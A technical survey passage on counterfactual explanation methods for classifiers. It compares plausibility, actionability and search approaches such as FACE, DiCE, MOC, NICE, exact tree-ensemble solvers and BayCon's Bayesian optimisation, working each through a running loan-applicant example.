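Suppose a direct step covers a distance of 0.15 through a region with density 0.05. If FACE weights each distance by the negative natural log of the density, the step has a weighted length of 0.15 × 3.0 = 0.45. A detour of two steps, each covering 0.1 at density 0.5, has a weighted length of 2 × 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.14, so FACE selects the detour.

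Poyiadzi and colleagues gave another reason to avoid sparse regions. Classifiers tend to be less reliable there, especially near the boundary. If an applicant follows the advice and the model approves the loan, the approval may be a mistake, and the applicant may default. This argument applies to plausibility in general and is better than realism alone because it concerns harm to the applicant.

But a chain of different people isn't evidence that anyone has moved along it. A dataset might contain renters with incomes of 40, 50, 60 and 70 because they have different professions, not because renters' incomes tend to rise. The limit ε is also hard to set. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) notes that a small ε follows the dense regions more accurately but excludes people in sparse ones, including any underrepresented population. Those people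 get no explanation from FACE, although many counterfactuals exist for them.

### Counterfactuals with no real example behind them

A classifier labels every possible input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. It can therefore predict approval in small pockets of inputs where no approved applicant has ever appeared. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues measured how often such pockets occur near the people who need explanations.

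They called a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. Because they treated the model as a black box, they approximated the path with a chain of closely spaced points that the model all gives the same label.

For each test instance, they found the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They sampled many points within that distance of the instance, kept those with the other label and checked which belonged to the same connected group as the training example. If some points did not, they widened the search to see whether a different training example could justify those points.

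They ran this test mostly on random forests with 200 trees:

| Data and model | Instances with any unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (synthetic), random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

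On the small Iris dataset of flower measurements, 41% of instances had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby.

The figures in the first column are high, but a single tiny pocket is enough for an instance to be counted. A second test is closer to what people would receive. Laugel and colleagues ran three methods on only those instances where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the recidivism data, between 94% and 98% of the returned counterfactuals were justified. The worst result was 63%, for two of the methods on Iris. So the pockets were common in 2019, but the methods usually returned justified counterfactuals, even for the riskiest instances.

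One of the better-performing methods, HCLS, tries to maximise the classifier's confidence. Laugel and colleagues suggested that this moves its counterfactuals further from x and makes them more likely to fall outside the pockets. This is an argument for using a graded score even after the label has changed, though the differences between HCLS and the weaker method were small on most datasets.

Justification is also a much weaker requirement than plausibility, because a path can run through regions with no data as long as the label stays the same. The loan model is a weighted sum, so the applications it approves form one connected region. A single correctly approved applicant in the training data is therefore enough to justify every counterfactual in that region, however implausible.

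### Whether the applicant can get there

A plausible candidate may not be actionable, because plausibility depends only on the candidate, while actionability depends on the change from x to the candidate. For example, an application from a 30-year-old is equally plausible as a counterfactual for a 25-year-old or a 40-year-old, but only the 25-year-old can reach that age, by waiting.

Methods usually handle actionability with rules. *PAR* (Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) specifies that some features must not change, such as race and sex in the Adult census dataset, and that others may only increase, such as age and education. *FCx* (2026) scores such constraints separately from plausibility, reporting both the share of counterfactuals that satisfy its logical rules and the counterfactuals' LOF.

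The comparison by Sabu and colleagues shows that plausible counterfactuals are often not actionable. On the Adult data, FACE always changed the label, and its counterfactuals were much more plausible than DiCE's, with an average NLL of 14.5 against 21.3. But only 57% of FACE's counterfactuals were actionable, compared with 47% of DiCE's. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, 40% of FACE's were actionable and below 1% of DiCE's. FACE can exclude forbidden changes in its second step, but only if someone specifies them, because staying near real people doesn't automatically rule them out.

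A further requirement, causal feasibility, concerns what else will change when the person acts, as in the earlier example of a raise that also increases savings. The counterfactual in which the loan applicant pays off the debt and stays in the job for six more years may be plausible, and the applicant may be able to do both. But income is unlikely to stay at exactly 40 for six years, so the applicant will probably never be in the position that the counterfactual describes.

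Sabu and colleagues include a few causal rules, for example that education can increase only if age does too. This rule excludes an instant degree, but any increase in age satisfies it, even one much shorter than the degree takes. Such rules remove some impossible combinations but don't predict what would happen.

### Plausible or close

Any plausibility requirement removes some candidates, so the nearest counterfactual that satisfies it can't be closer than the nearest counterfactual overall. How much further away it is depends on the data. If many real people are just across the decision boundary, the requirement adds no distance. If the approved applicants are mostly far from the boundary, then, as Dandl and colleagues point out, insisting on proximity leads to unrealistic counterfactuals.

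PAR is designed to favour plausibility. Instead of minimising distance, Sabu and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the candidate among accepted people, and treat the label, proximity and the actionability rules as constraints:

maximise log p⁺(x′) subject to h(x′) = 1 and x′ ∈ F(x)

Here p⁺ is a density model of the accepted class, and F(x) is the set of candidates that meet the other requirements for this person. Solving this for each person is slow, so the method trains a neural network to approximate the solutions. An optional local search then repairs invalid candidates and reverses unnecessary changes.

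They compared PAR with LiCE, an older method that also uses a density model but solves an exact optimisation problem for each person. In the table, distance is L1 scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD), and "Give Me Some Credit" is a dataset of borrowers.

| Data | Method | Validity | NLL | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | LiCE | 92% | 12.85 | 1.68 | 2.90 |
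| | PAR | 94% | 11.76 | 9.23 | 4.75 |
| | PAR with local search | 98% | 11.27 | 6.43 | 3.26 |
| German Credit | LiCE | 99% | 29.54 | 0.47 | 1.22 |
| | PAR | 95% | 18.18 | 10.49 | 6.92 |
| | PAR with local search | 100% | 18.91 | 6.00 | 3.59 |
| Give Me Some Credit | LiCE | 6% | 27.41 | 15.21 | 5.20 |
| | PAR | 86% | 16.96 | 11.86 | 4.65 |
| | PAR with local search | 99% | 15.13 | 6.28 | 2.22 |

On German Credit, PAR's counterfactuals have a much lower NLL than LiCE's, but they are 22 times as far from the original and change almost seven features instead of one or two. Sabu and colleagues conclude that higher plausibility often requires sacrificing proximity.

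The distances support half of that conclusion, because LiCE's counterfactuals are clearly closer to the original inputs on Adult and German Credit. The plausibility figures are harder to interpret because PAR computes the NLL after binning numerical features, whereas LiCE's NLL comes from a different density model fitted to the original values. Changing the representation, such as from pounds to thousands of pounds, can alter the NLL without making a counterfactual more or less plausible.

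Methods that share the original representation don't show the trade-off either. On German Credit, LiCE has a lower NLL and a much shorter distance than DiCE (35.95 and 7.04) and FACE (44.26 and 7.87). A method that searches poorly can be worse at both goals, so differences between methods may reflect how well they search more than any conflict between the goals.

Comparing PAR with and without local search avoids the problem of representation. On German Credit, local search cut the distance from 10.49 to 6.00 but raised the NLL from 18.18 to 18.91, which makes the average candidate roughly half as likely. Candidates therefore became closer but less plausible, although the rise in NLL is smaller than the variation between test runs. On the other two datasets, local search improved both distance and NLL, because some of PAR's original changes had not made its candidates closer or more plausible.

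A plausible candidate can also fail to change the label, so the label still has to be checked. Sabu and colleagues retrained PAR without the loss term that rewards the desired prediction, leaving the density models to guide it. On Adult, 87% of the candidates still changed the label. On German Credit only 5% did, although their NLL of 18.88 was almost the same as with the full loss.

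## How the main families of methods search

The loan model has only about 216,000 possible whole-number applications, so a computer could test them all and keep the best. A model with 20 features that take ten values each has 10²⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to test, so a method has to choose which ones to try. The main families differ in how they choose.

| Family | Access needed | Success signal | Main weakness |
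|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | gradients | graded | can stop at an input with the wrong label |
| Label-only sampling | labels | hard | needs very many queries |
| Evolutionary search | scores | graded | returns some candidates with the wrong label |
| Copying from a real neighbour | scores and a dataset | graded | can use only the neighbour's values |
| Prototype-guided search | scores or gradients, and a dataset | graded | slow |
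| Exact solvers | the whole model | hard | can take too long on large models |
| One-pass generators | labels and a dataset, for training | graded, sometimes from a second network | can miss the target label |

Bayesian optimisation, which BayCon uses, also needs only to query the model, but it fits a surrogate model to the results to choose the next query.

### Following the slope

Gradient descent, which Wachter and colleagues and DiCE use, changes all the features at once, each in proportion to its effect on the loss. The loan applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 2 years in the job. With each feature divided by its range, a full-range increase in income raises z by 8, a full-range decrease in debt raises it by 5, and a full-range increase in job years raises it by 2. Using DiCE's hinge loss and a step size of 0.01, the first step moves income by 8% of its range, debt by 5% and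 job years by 2%. The applicant then has an income of 48, a debt of 17.5 and 2.4 job years, and z rises from −2.6 to −1.67. After three steps, the applicant has an income of 64, a debt of 12.5 and 3.2 job years, and the model approves the loan (z = 0.19). This example leaves out the distance penalty, which would shorten the steps.

The search took only three steps, but it changed all three features. DiCE therefore runs a second pass that reverses unnecessary numerical changes. Here it could return job years to 2, since z would still be 0.07.

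Categories are harder because they have no intermediate values. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own number, so a renter has rent = 1 and own = 0. Gradient steps can then produce rent = 0.6 and own = 0.4. According to Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, DiCE adds a penalty that keeps each group of numbers in proportion, then picks the category with the largest number. This rounding can undo an approval. In the loan model, own = 0.4 adds 0.16 to z, but rounding the candidate back to a renter removes that gain. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's comparison includes a version of Wachter and colleagues' method that avoids the problem by changing only numerical features.

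Other methods, such as REVISE, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a few numbers and expands them again. They run the descent on the compressed numbers, and the expanded result tends to look like a real record.

Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, or any counterfactual at all. On a neural network, the loss can have many local minima. *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) points out that some of them don't have the desired prediction. In Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's tests on six datasets, Wachter and colleagues' method averaged 86% validity, and reached only 66% on the MAGIC telescope data. DiCE reached 100% on all six.

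### Sampling outwards with labels only

If the model returns only labels, there is no slope to follow. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed a method called Growing Spheres for this situation. It needs no dataset either, only x and the ability to query the model. The cost it tries to minimise is

c(x, x′) = L2 distance + γ × number of changed features

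where γ sets the weight of sparsity. Because the count changes in jumps, the method deals with distance and sparsity one after the other:

1. **Generation.** Sample n points at random from a small ball around x with radius η. If any of them has a different label, halve the radius and repeat until none does, so as not to miss a closer boundary. Then sample from larger and larger shells around x until a point has a different label, and keep the closest such point.
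2. **Feature selection.** Put the feature with the smallest change back to its original value and check the label. Continue until the original label returns, then go back one step.

Suppose the generation step finds an application with income 64, debt 12 and 3 job years, which the model approves (z = 0.22). Job years have changed least relative to their range, so the search resets them to 2 first, and the model still approves (z = 0.12). Restoring the debt of 20 would lower z to −0.68, so the search stops and returns income 64 and debt 12. This order assumes that the smallest changes matter least. If a small change in one influential feature flipped the label, the search stops immediately and keeps all the other changes, even useless ones.

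The returned candidate always has a different label, because the method checks the label before returning it. The candidate is the nearest only among the points sampled. The method requires every feature to be on the same numerical scale and has no special rule for categorical features.

The larger problem is the number of queries. Laugel and colleagues used η = 0.001 and n = 10,000 to explain a random forest that predicts whether a news article will be popular. With the same settings, the search would need about 2.7 million queries for the loan applicant, since the boundary is 0.27 away in range-scaled L2 distance and the search would pass through about 270 shells. Nearly all of those queries return "refuse" and don't show which direction is better. Thicker shells would reduce the number of queries but make the result less precise.

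CCHVAE runs the same kind of outward search in an autoencoder's compressed representation of the data. It still needs many queries, but each sample decodes into something that resembles a real record.

### Evolving a population

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, combines and changes them at random, and lets the best survive. MOC, short for multi-objective counterfactuals, judges candidates on four objectives, all of which it minimises:

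- the distance from the model's score to the target interval, such as [0.5, 1]
- the Gower distance from x
- the number of changed features
- the Gower distance to the nearest real data points

A genetic algorithm can start with candidates that have random feature values, some of which it resets to those of x, the input being explained. In each generation, it mixes the features of pairs of candidates and mutates the results by adding random noise to numbers and swapping categories. It then resets some features to their values in x to encourage counterfactuals that change few features. This method works on any mixture of numerical and categorical features and needs no gradients.

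MOC chooses the survivors with a version of NSGA-II, the "nondominated sorting genetic algorithm". One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. NSGA-II first selects candidates that no other candidate dominates. Among equally ranked candidates, it selects those in less crowded areas, which keeps the population diverse. MOC measures crowding in the feature values as well as in the objectives. As Dandl and colleagues describe it, the search ends after a fixed number of generations or when the set of solutions stops improving significantly.

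Candidate c4 (income 71) is almost approved, while c5 (income 45) is far from approval but closer to x. Because MOC grades validity, neither candidate dominates the other, and both can survive. If validity were scored only as approved or not approved, they would tie on validity and on the number of changed features, and c5 would be better on distance. Candidate c4 would then rank below c5 unless it was more plausible, even though it is a much better starting point for the next generation.

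MOC returns every nondominated candidate from all generations, including some that miss the target prediction, which the user has to filter out. In an example from Dandl and colleagues using the German Credit data, a random forest gave a customer a 38% probability of being a good risk. They asked for at least 60% and kept age and length of employment fixed. MOC returned 82 candidates, of which only 40 reached 60%. A candidate that hardly changes x is difficult to beat on distance, so it can stay in the set even if its prediction is far from the target.

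### Copying values from a real neighbour

A method can take feature values from the data instead of inventing them. The simplest version, WhatIf, returns the most similar real person with a different predicted label. The search is fast and the result is plausible, but that person usually differs from the original in many features.

*NICE* (2021) keeps only some of those differences. It finds the nearest person whom the model correctly assigns to another class, then copies that person's values into x one at a time. In each round it tries every remaining feature and keeps the copy with the highest reward. In Dandl and colleagues' version, the reward is the progress towards the target interval divided by a penalty, which can reflect proximity, sparsity or plausibility.

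Suppose the loan applicant's nearest approved neighbour is a home owner with income 70, debt 5 and 6 job years. With added Gower distance as the cost, the first round looks like this:

| Value copied | p | Progress towards 0.5 | Added distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 70 | 0.45 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 5.1 |
| Debt 5 | 0.25 | 0.181 | 0.075 | 2.4 |
| 6 job years | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.6 |
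| Home owner | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.250 | 0.1 |

NICE keeps the income of 70. In the second round, any of the other three values would be enough for approval, and changing job years adds the least distance. The explanation is therefore an income of 70 and 6 years in the job (p = 0.55).

With a hard score, all four rewards in the first round would have been zero, because no single copied value changes the label. The rewards would have given no basis for starting with income.

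Copying handles categories without special treatment, and it guarantees a counterfactual as long as the data contain a suitable neighbour, because in the worst case the method copies every value and ends up at that neighbour. But it can only change a feature to the neighbour's value. Candidate c1, which changes only income, to 73, is closer to x (0.0825 against 0.125), but NICE can't reach it because the neighbour's income is 70.

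Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with versions of NICE and WhatIf extended to return several counterfactuals, using six datasets and five types of model. MOC changed fewer features on average and usually stayed closer to x, while NICE's counterfactuals were closer to real data. On a measure combining these three criteria, MOC scored slightly better than NICE. WhatIf was the fastest. Their version of NICE took 17 times as long as MOC on data with 100 features, partly because it continued copying feature values from the neighbour until it had reproduced the neighbour completely, and repeated this process for each of three rewards.

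### Steering towards a prototype

Prototype-guided search uses real data to guide the candidate toward another class. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) builds a prototype for each class by averaging the encodings of the K members nearest to x. The encodings come from an encoder, the compressing half of an autoencoder. The method then chooses the nearest prototype from another class and adds the candidate's distance from it to the loss. Without an encoder, a real data point near x can replace the average.

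The rest of the loss still encourages a different label and a small change. *DA-DGCEx* (2021), which builds on this method, describes the prototype term as a way to speed up the search. The term is also useful where the model's score is flat, as it is between the jumps of a decision tree, because the distance to the prototype still changes with every step. But moving towards a typical approved applicant doesn't guarantee approval on the way, so the label needs a separate check. Computing the distance also requires encoding categories such as housing as numbers, and the result depends on the encoding.

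### Exact solvers

None of these methods can prove that its answer is the nearest counterfactual. An exact solver can, but it needs the whole model, which it translates into mathematical constraints. It then minimises the distance, with the desired label as a hard constraint. If there are several goals, someone has to weight them or rank them by priority. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* explains that, when goals are ranked, the solver optimises them one by one and lets each later goal worsen the earlier ones only slightly.

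For a linear model such as the loan example, this is easy because the boundary is flat. It is also easy for a single decision tree, because each leaf, or final branch, covers a box of inputs with the same prediction. If one leaf approves everyone with an income of at least 60 and a debt of at most 15, the point in it nearest to the applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 15 and everything else unchanged. The solver finds the nearest point in every approving leaf and picks the closest one.

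A random forest's prediction for an input depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. A forest of 100 trees with eight leaves each has up to 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because they require contradictory conditions, such as an income both below 30 and above 60. But when Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the possible combinations in small forests, the number still grew exponentially and passed a million with only a handful of trees.

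#### Which models are hard

Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on how hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual. Algorithms with a running time polynomial in the size of the problem exist for:

- single linear classifiers
- single decision trees, and related diagrams in which branches can merge
- monotonic classifiers, in which raising a given feature can move the decision in only one direction

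The problem is NP-hard for neural networks with the common ReLU activation and for ensembles, including ensembles of linear models. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with continuous features, it is solvable in polynomial time under L2 distance but NP-complete under L1.

Finding a counterfactual for these models is hard because they can represent logical formulas. If the features are yes-or-no values, a network can represent a formula by giving the desired output only when the features make that formula true. Finding a counterfactual then means finding values that satisfy the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies classifiers that are logical formulas and finds that even checking a proposed explanation is hard under several definitions of the term.

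Accepting an approximate solution doesn't make the search tractable in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution whose value under Wachter and colleagues' objective is within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models.

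Extra requirements can also make an easy problem hard. Finding the nearest plausible counterfactual for a linear classifier is NP-complete if the plausibility test is a neural network.

These are worst-case results, and most of them assume yes-or-no features. Artelt and colleagues note that the complexity for continuous features is largely unexplored and suggest aiming for reasonably good counterfactuals instead of optimal ones.

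#### What solvers manage in practice

Exact search is now practical for forests of shallow trees. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that changing a numeric feature can affect a forest's prediction only if the change crosses a split threshold. If the trees split income only at 35, 50 and 60, incomes of 51 and 59 give the same prediction, other features being equal, so the solver needs to consider only four income ranges. For a categorical feature, the solver must choose exactly one category.

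Tests of this approach, called CPCF, covered ten datasets and mostly used forests of 100 trees of depth 5. When the forest averaged its trees' scores, CPCF's median time to find the nearest counterfactual and prove it was the nearest ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets, compared with 5.8 to 62 seconds for an older solver, OCEAN. When each tree cast a single vote, a Boolean logic solver was the fastest, but numerical scores made its encoding much larger and slower to solve.

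The nearest counterfactual is often implausible. An outlier detector classified only 18% of CPCF's counterfactuals as plausible on the Seeds data, compared with 96% on Adult. Making plausibility a constraint raised the share to 100% on every dataset, and median run times rose to between 9 and 43 seconds.

OCEAN can be slow on deeper trees. Khouna and colleagues used trees of depth up to 8, whereas Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada used fully grown trees, often with an average depth above 20. OCEAN exceeded their 500-second limit on six of nine forests under both distances they tried. Their method, LIRE, searches only regions that contain a real data point. On the Spambase email data, LIRE took 0.006 seconds and OCEAN took 75, but LIRE's counterfactuals were about 11 times as far from x in L2 distance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise describes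 linear models as straightforward, and deep networks and large tree ensembles as computationally challenging.

### Producing a counterfactual in one pass

The families above start a new search for each person. A generative method trains a network once on many people, and the network then produces each counterfactual directly. PAR, from Sabu and colleagues, works this way, and so does FlowCF, which Panagiotou and Ntoutsi released in October 2026. In the loan example, FlowCF's training would have three steps:

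1. **Transport.** Pair each refused applicant with the 10 most similar approved applicants, and train a network to predict the change from one to the other. For a numerical feature it predicts an amount to add, and for a categorical feature it predicts the probability of each new category.
2. **Sparsity.** Train a second network, the gate, to give each feature a value between 0 and 1. A value of 0 keeps the original feature and 1 applies the full change. The loss penalises open gates as well as candidates that miss the target label.
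3. **Joint training.** Freeze the gate and retrain the first network so that the remaining changes become smaller.

When FlowCF explains a decision, it rounds the gates to 0 or 1, so a feature with a closed gate keeps exactly its original value. This avoids accidental changes, such as a debt of 20 becoming 19.99. Closing the gate for race or age also guarantees that the feature stays the same.

FlowCF doesn't query the original model at this stage. It relies on what it learned from its imitation of that model, so it can't detect when a counterfactual fails. Its validity averaged 94% over the six datasets but was 84% on Credit default. One label query per person would reveal the failures but not fix them. DiCoFlex, another one-pass method, generates up to 100 candidates per person and uses their labels to choose among them. Its validity was 100% on all six datasets.

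FlowCF changed 29% of numerical features on average, while every other method changed at least 89%. But it changed 39% of categorical features, against 15% for DiCE, and the reported distance covers only numerical features. On Adult, which has four numerical and eight categorical features, the shares work out to about 4.9 changed features per person for FlowCF and 3.2 for DiCE, so FlowCF's explanations were less sparse there. On the other three mixed datasets, FlowCF changed fewer features in total than DiCE.

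### The CEL benchmark

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi were testing their own method. The broadest recent comparison is CEL, which Furman and colleagues published in July 2026. It covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for regression. Ten of the methods explain individual predictions, and the other four search for changes that work for a group or for everyone. Every method explained the same two types of model: logistic regression and a neural network for classification, and their equivalents for regression. The comparison used five splits of the data.

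They measured validity, distance, the share of changed features, plausibility according to a density model, and computing time. Their main comparison for classification covers seven methods that explain individual predictions:

| Goal | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | PPCEF and CCHVAE, near 100% throughout | Artelt (most variable), CADEX (on mixed data) |
| Distance | CADEX, then PPCEF and CCHVAE | SACE |
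| Few changed features | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX | not singled out |
| Plausibility | PPCEF and CCHVAE | DiCE and CADEX |
| Average time | CCHVAE (11.7 seconds) | CEGP (474.4 seconds) |

PPCEF uses a density model to keep its counterfactuals plausible, CADEX adapts an adversarial attack, and SACE builds on past cases. CEGP is the prototype-guided method described above, and "Artelt" is an earlier method by Artelt and Hammer that restricts the search to dense regions.

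Most of the seven methods had perfect validity, so they differed mainly on the other goals, and no method led on all of those. PPCEF and CCHVAE came closest, with near-perfect validity, high plausibility and fairly short distances, but DiCE changed fewer features. Methods that look for a single change to work for everyone were much less reliable. One of them, AReS, had a validity of only 17% on the Adult dataset.

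The rankings depend on the set-up. CCHVAE's validity is near 100% in CEL, but Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, who used a different neural network and implementation, measured 90% on average and 84% on the Lending Club data. CEL doesn't include Growing Spheres, MOC, NICE, FlowCF or the exact solvers, and all its models have usable gradients, so it can't show which method is best for a random forest or for a model that returns only labels.

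The regression results include CEARM, the Bayesian optimisation method by Spooner and colleagues. It missed the target value by an average of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as Wachter and colleagues' gradient method. But the gradient method produced more plausible counterfactuals and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 69.5 for CEARM. This is a good reason to use gradients where they exist, but Bayesian optimisation can also explain models that have none.

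## BayCon step by step

*BayCon* (Romashov, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2022) combines random sampling that favours small changes with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier queries to choose later ones. It needs only a model's predictions and works for classification and regression. Romashov and colleagues believed it was the first counterfactual explainer to use Bayesian optimisation, but Spooner and colleagues had said the same about their own method a year earlier.

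### The score

BayCon gives every candidate a score and looks for the highest one:

F = S_x × S_y × S_f

S_x is 1 minus the Gower distance from the explained instance, S_y is the output score, and S_f is the share of features that stay the same. All three run from 0 to 1.

The published BayCon paper defines S_f as the number of features that differ, divided by the total number of features. Maximising that would reward extra changes, which contradicts the paper's statement that scores are higher when fewer features change. Spagnol and colleagues, three of whom also worked on BayCon, later defined S_f as the number of equal features divided by the total, and attributed that definition to BayCon. Only this later definition is consistent with the results.

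For classification, S_y is a hard score. The loan candidates therefore score as follows:

| | S_x | S_y | S_f | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (income 73) | 0.918 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.688 |
| c2 (income 80) | 0.900 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| c3 (income 65, debt 4) | 0.858 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.429 |
| c4 (income 71) | 0.923 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| c5 (income 45) | 0.988 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Because the factors multiply, a refused application scores 0 however close it is to x. Among approved applications, each changed feature lowers the score through both S_x and S_f. With m features, a counterfactual that moves one feature across its whole range scores (m − 1)²/m². One that changes two features, even by tiny amounts, scores less than (m − 2)/m, which is always lower. In the loan model, these two values are 0.5625 and 0.5. So BayCon's score ranks any counterfactual with one changed feature above any with two, and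 c1 is the best whole-number application in the loan example.

For regression, the user gives a target range and S_y is graded. It is 1 if the prediction falls inside the range, and otherwise

S_y = 1 − |f(x′) − d| / (|f(x) − d| + 1)

where d is the end of the range nearer to the candidate's prediction. In one of Romashov and colleagues' examples, a model predicts 3,141 bike rentals and the target is 4,500 to 5,000. A candidate with a prediction of 4,400 gets 1 − 100/1,360 = 0.93, while the unchanged input gets 0.0007. If a candidate's prediction is much further from the range than the original was, the formula gives a negative number, which has to be cut off at 0 to keep the score in its intended range.

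The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also makes the score depend on the units of the output. The 1 hardly matters when the output is in thousands of bikes. But with the loan model's approval probability as the output and a target of [0.5, 1], the same formula would already give the unchanged application a score of 0.70.

### A forest that predicts the score

Bayesian optimisation is a way to find the maximum of a function with few evaluations. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends it for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 continuous inputs. The method uses a surrogate model and an acquisition function. The surrogate is a fast model, fitted to the candidates scored so far, that predicts a new candidate's score and how uncertain that prediction is. The acquisition function combines the predicted score and its uncertainty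 into one number, which determines which candidate to query next.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of nearby inputs as correlated. Its uncertainty is small near inputs the search has already tried and grows with distance from them. But the time needed to fit it grows with the cube of the number of scored candidates. BayCon uses a random forest with 100 trees instead. Forests also handle categories without special treatment, and Kim and Choi (2022) note in *On Uncertainty Estimation by Tree-based Surrogate Models in Sequential Model-based Optimization* that they tend to cope better with many features.

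For each candidate, the forest receives the distance from x in every feature, the number of changed features and the Gower distance. The paper doesn't specify whether the feature distances are signed. If they aren't, incomes of 30 and 50 give the forest identical inputs for this applicant, although only the higher income brings approval closer.

Each tree predicts a value of F. The average of these predictions is the forest's estimate, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty. If 40 of the 100 trees predict 0.69 for a candidate and 60 predict 0, the mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.34.

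This is a rough measure of uncertainty. SMAC, a tool that tunes the settings of other algorithms, originally used the same calculation. According to *Hyperboost* (2021), later versions also included the variation within each tree's leaves. The difference matters when a leaf contains several candidates with different scores. If every tree puts a new candidate in a leaf where half the scores are 0 and half are 0.7, all the trees predict 0.35, so the spread between them is zero, but SMAC's later formula gives a spread of 0.35.

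Kim and Choi found a more basic problem when they fitted several surrogates to five noisy points from a sine curve. The ordinary random forest's spread did not reliably grow in the gaps between the points. Their explanation is that the data determine where an ordinary forest splits, so all inputs between two neighbouring splits get the same mean and spread. A region the search has never visited can therefore appear as certain as one it has visited often. They got better estimates by choosing split positions at random and giving each tree a larger resample of the data.

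### Expected improvement

The improvement from a candidate is the amount by which its score beats the best score so far, F⁺, or zero if it doesn't. Expected improvement is the average of that amount, assuming that the score follows a normal distribution with the surrogate's mean μ and spread σ:

EI = (μ − F⁺ − ξ) × Φ(Z) + σ × φ(Z), where Z = (μ − F⁺ − ξ) / σ

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. If σ is zero, EI is zero. The constant ξ, which BayCon sets to 0.01, encourages exploration by reducing the credit for small gains.

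Suppose the best score so far is 0.69, roughly that of c1, and the forest gives these estimates for three new candidates:

| Candidate | Mean | Spread | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.031 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.034 |

A and B have the same mean, but B is much more likely to turn out well above 0.69. C ranks first despite its low mean because the forest's prediction for it is so uncertain.

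An older rule, probability of improvement, ranks candidates only by their chance of beating the best score. It therefore favours near-certain but tiny gains over larger, less certain ones, as Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) explain in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*. They also report the experiments behind the value of 0.01. Daniel Lizotte found that this value worked well in almost all cases and that starting higher and lowering it did not help. Expected improvement considers only the next query, not how that query might help later ones. It is still among the most common acquisition functions, according to *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026).

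The normal distribution fits BayCon's classification scores badly. BayCon can compute S_x and S_f from the candidate without querying the model, so the only unknown is whether the model will give the desired label. The score is S_x × S_f if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If that product is 0.60 for candidate C, then C cannot beat 0.69, yet the formula still ranks it first. A surrogate that predicted only q, the probability of getting the label, would avoid this. The expected improvement, ignoring ξ, would then be q × (S_x × S_f − F⁺), or zero if the product is below F⁺.

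Spooner and colleagues made a related argument for regression: the surrogate should predict the model's output, and a formula should then compute the score. Suppose the score peaks at an output of 1, and two queries have returned outputs of 0 and 2. Any continuous model must produce an output of 1 somewhere between those inputs. A surrogate fitted to the outputs can help locate that point, but one fitted to the scores has only two low values. They compared the two designs on a logistic regression model with two features. The search that modelled the output found the target region within seven or eight samples, while the search that modelled the score showed no meaningful progress after eight. This was a single small experiment, but the reasoning also applies to BayCon, whose forest has to approximate two factors that are already known exactly.

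### The search loop

BayCon runs as follows:

1. Sample candidates near x, query the model and calculate their scores.
2. Fit the forest to the scores.
3. Sample new candidates around the best ones found so far, and add some from anywhere in the feature ranges.
4. Use the forest to estimate the mean and spread for each new candidate, and rank them by expected improvement.
5. Query the model on the highest-ranked candidates, score them and refit the forest.
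6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for at most 100 rounds.
7. Query the model on the stored neighbours of the best candidates, and add those that get the desired prediction to the results.
8. Remove outliers and return the rest.

During the search, BayCon also discards candidates whose score is below the current best. It can discard some of them without querying the model, since F can never exceed S_x × S_f. For example, once the search has found c1, it can rule out c3 using only c3's product of 0.429.

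#### How it samples

To generate candidates near x, BayCon draws each numerical value from a normal distribution centred on the original value and cut off at the ends of the feature's range. If the original income is 40, a value close to 40 is therefore more likely than one close to 100. BayCon draws categories with equal probability because they have no order. It samples around a promising candidate in the same way, with that candidate at the centre. To generate candidates from anywhere in the ranges, it draws both numerical values and categories uniformly, which lets the search escape a poor starting region.

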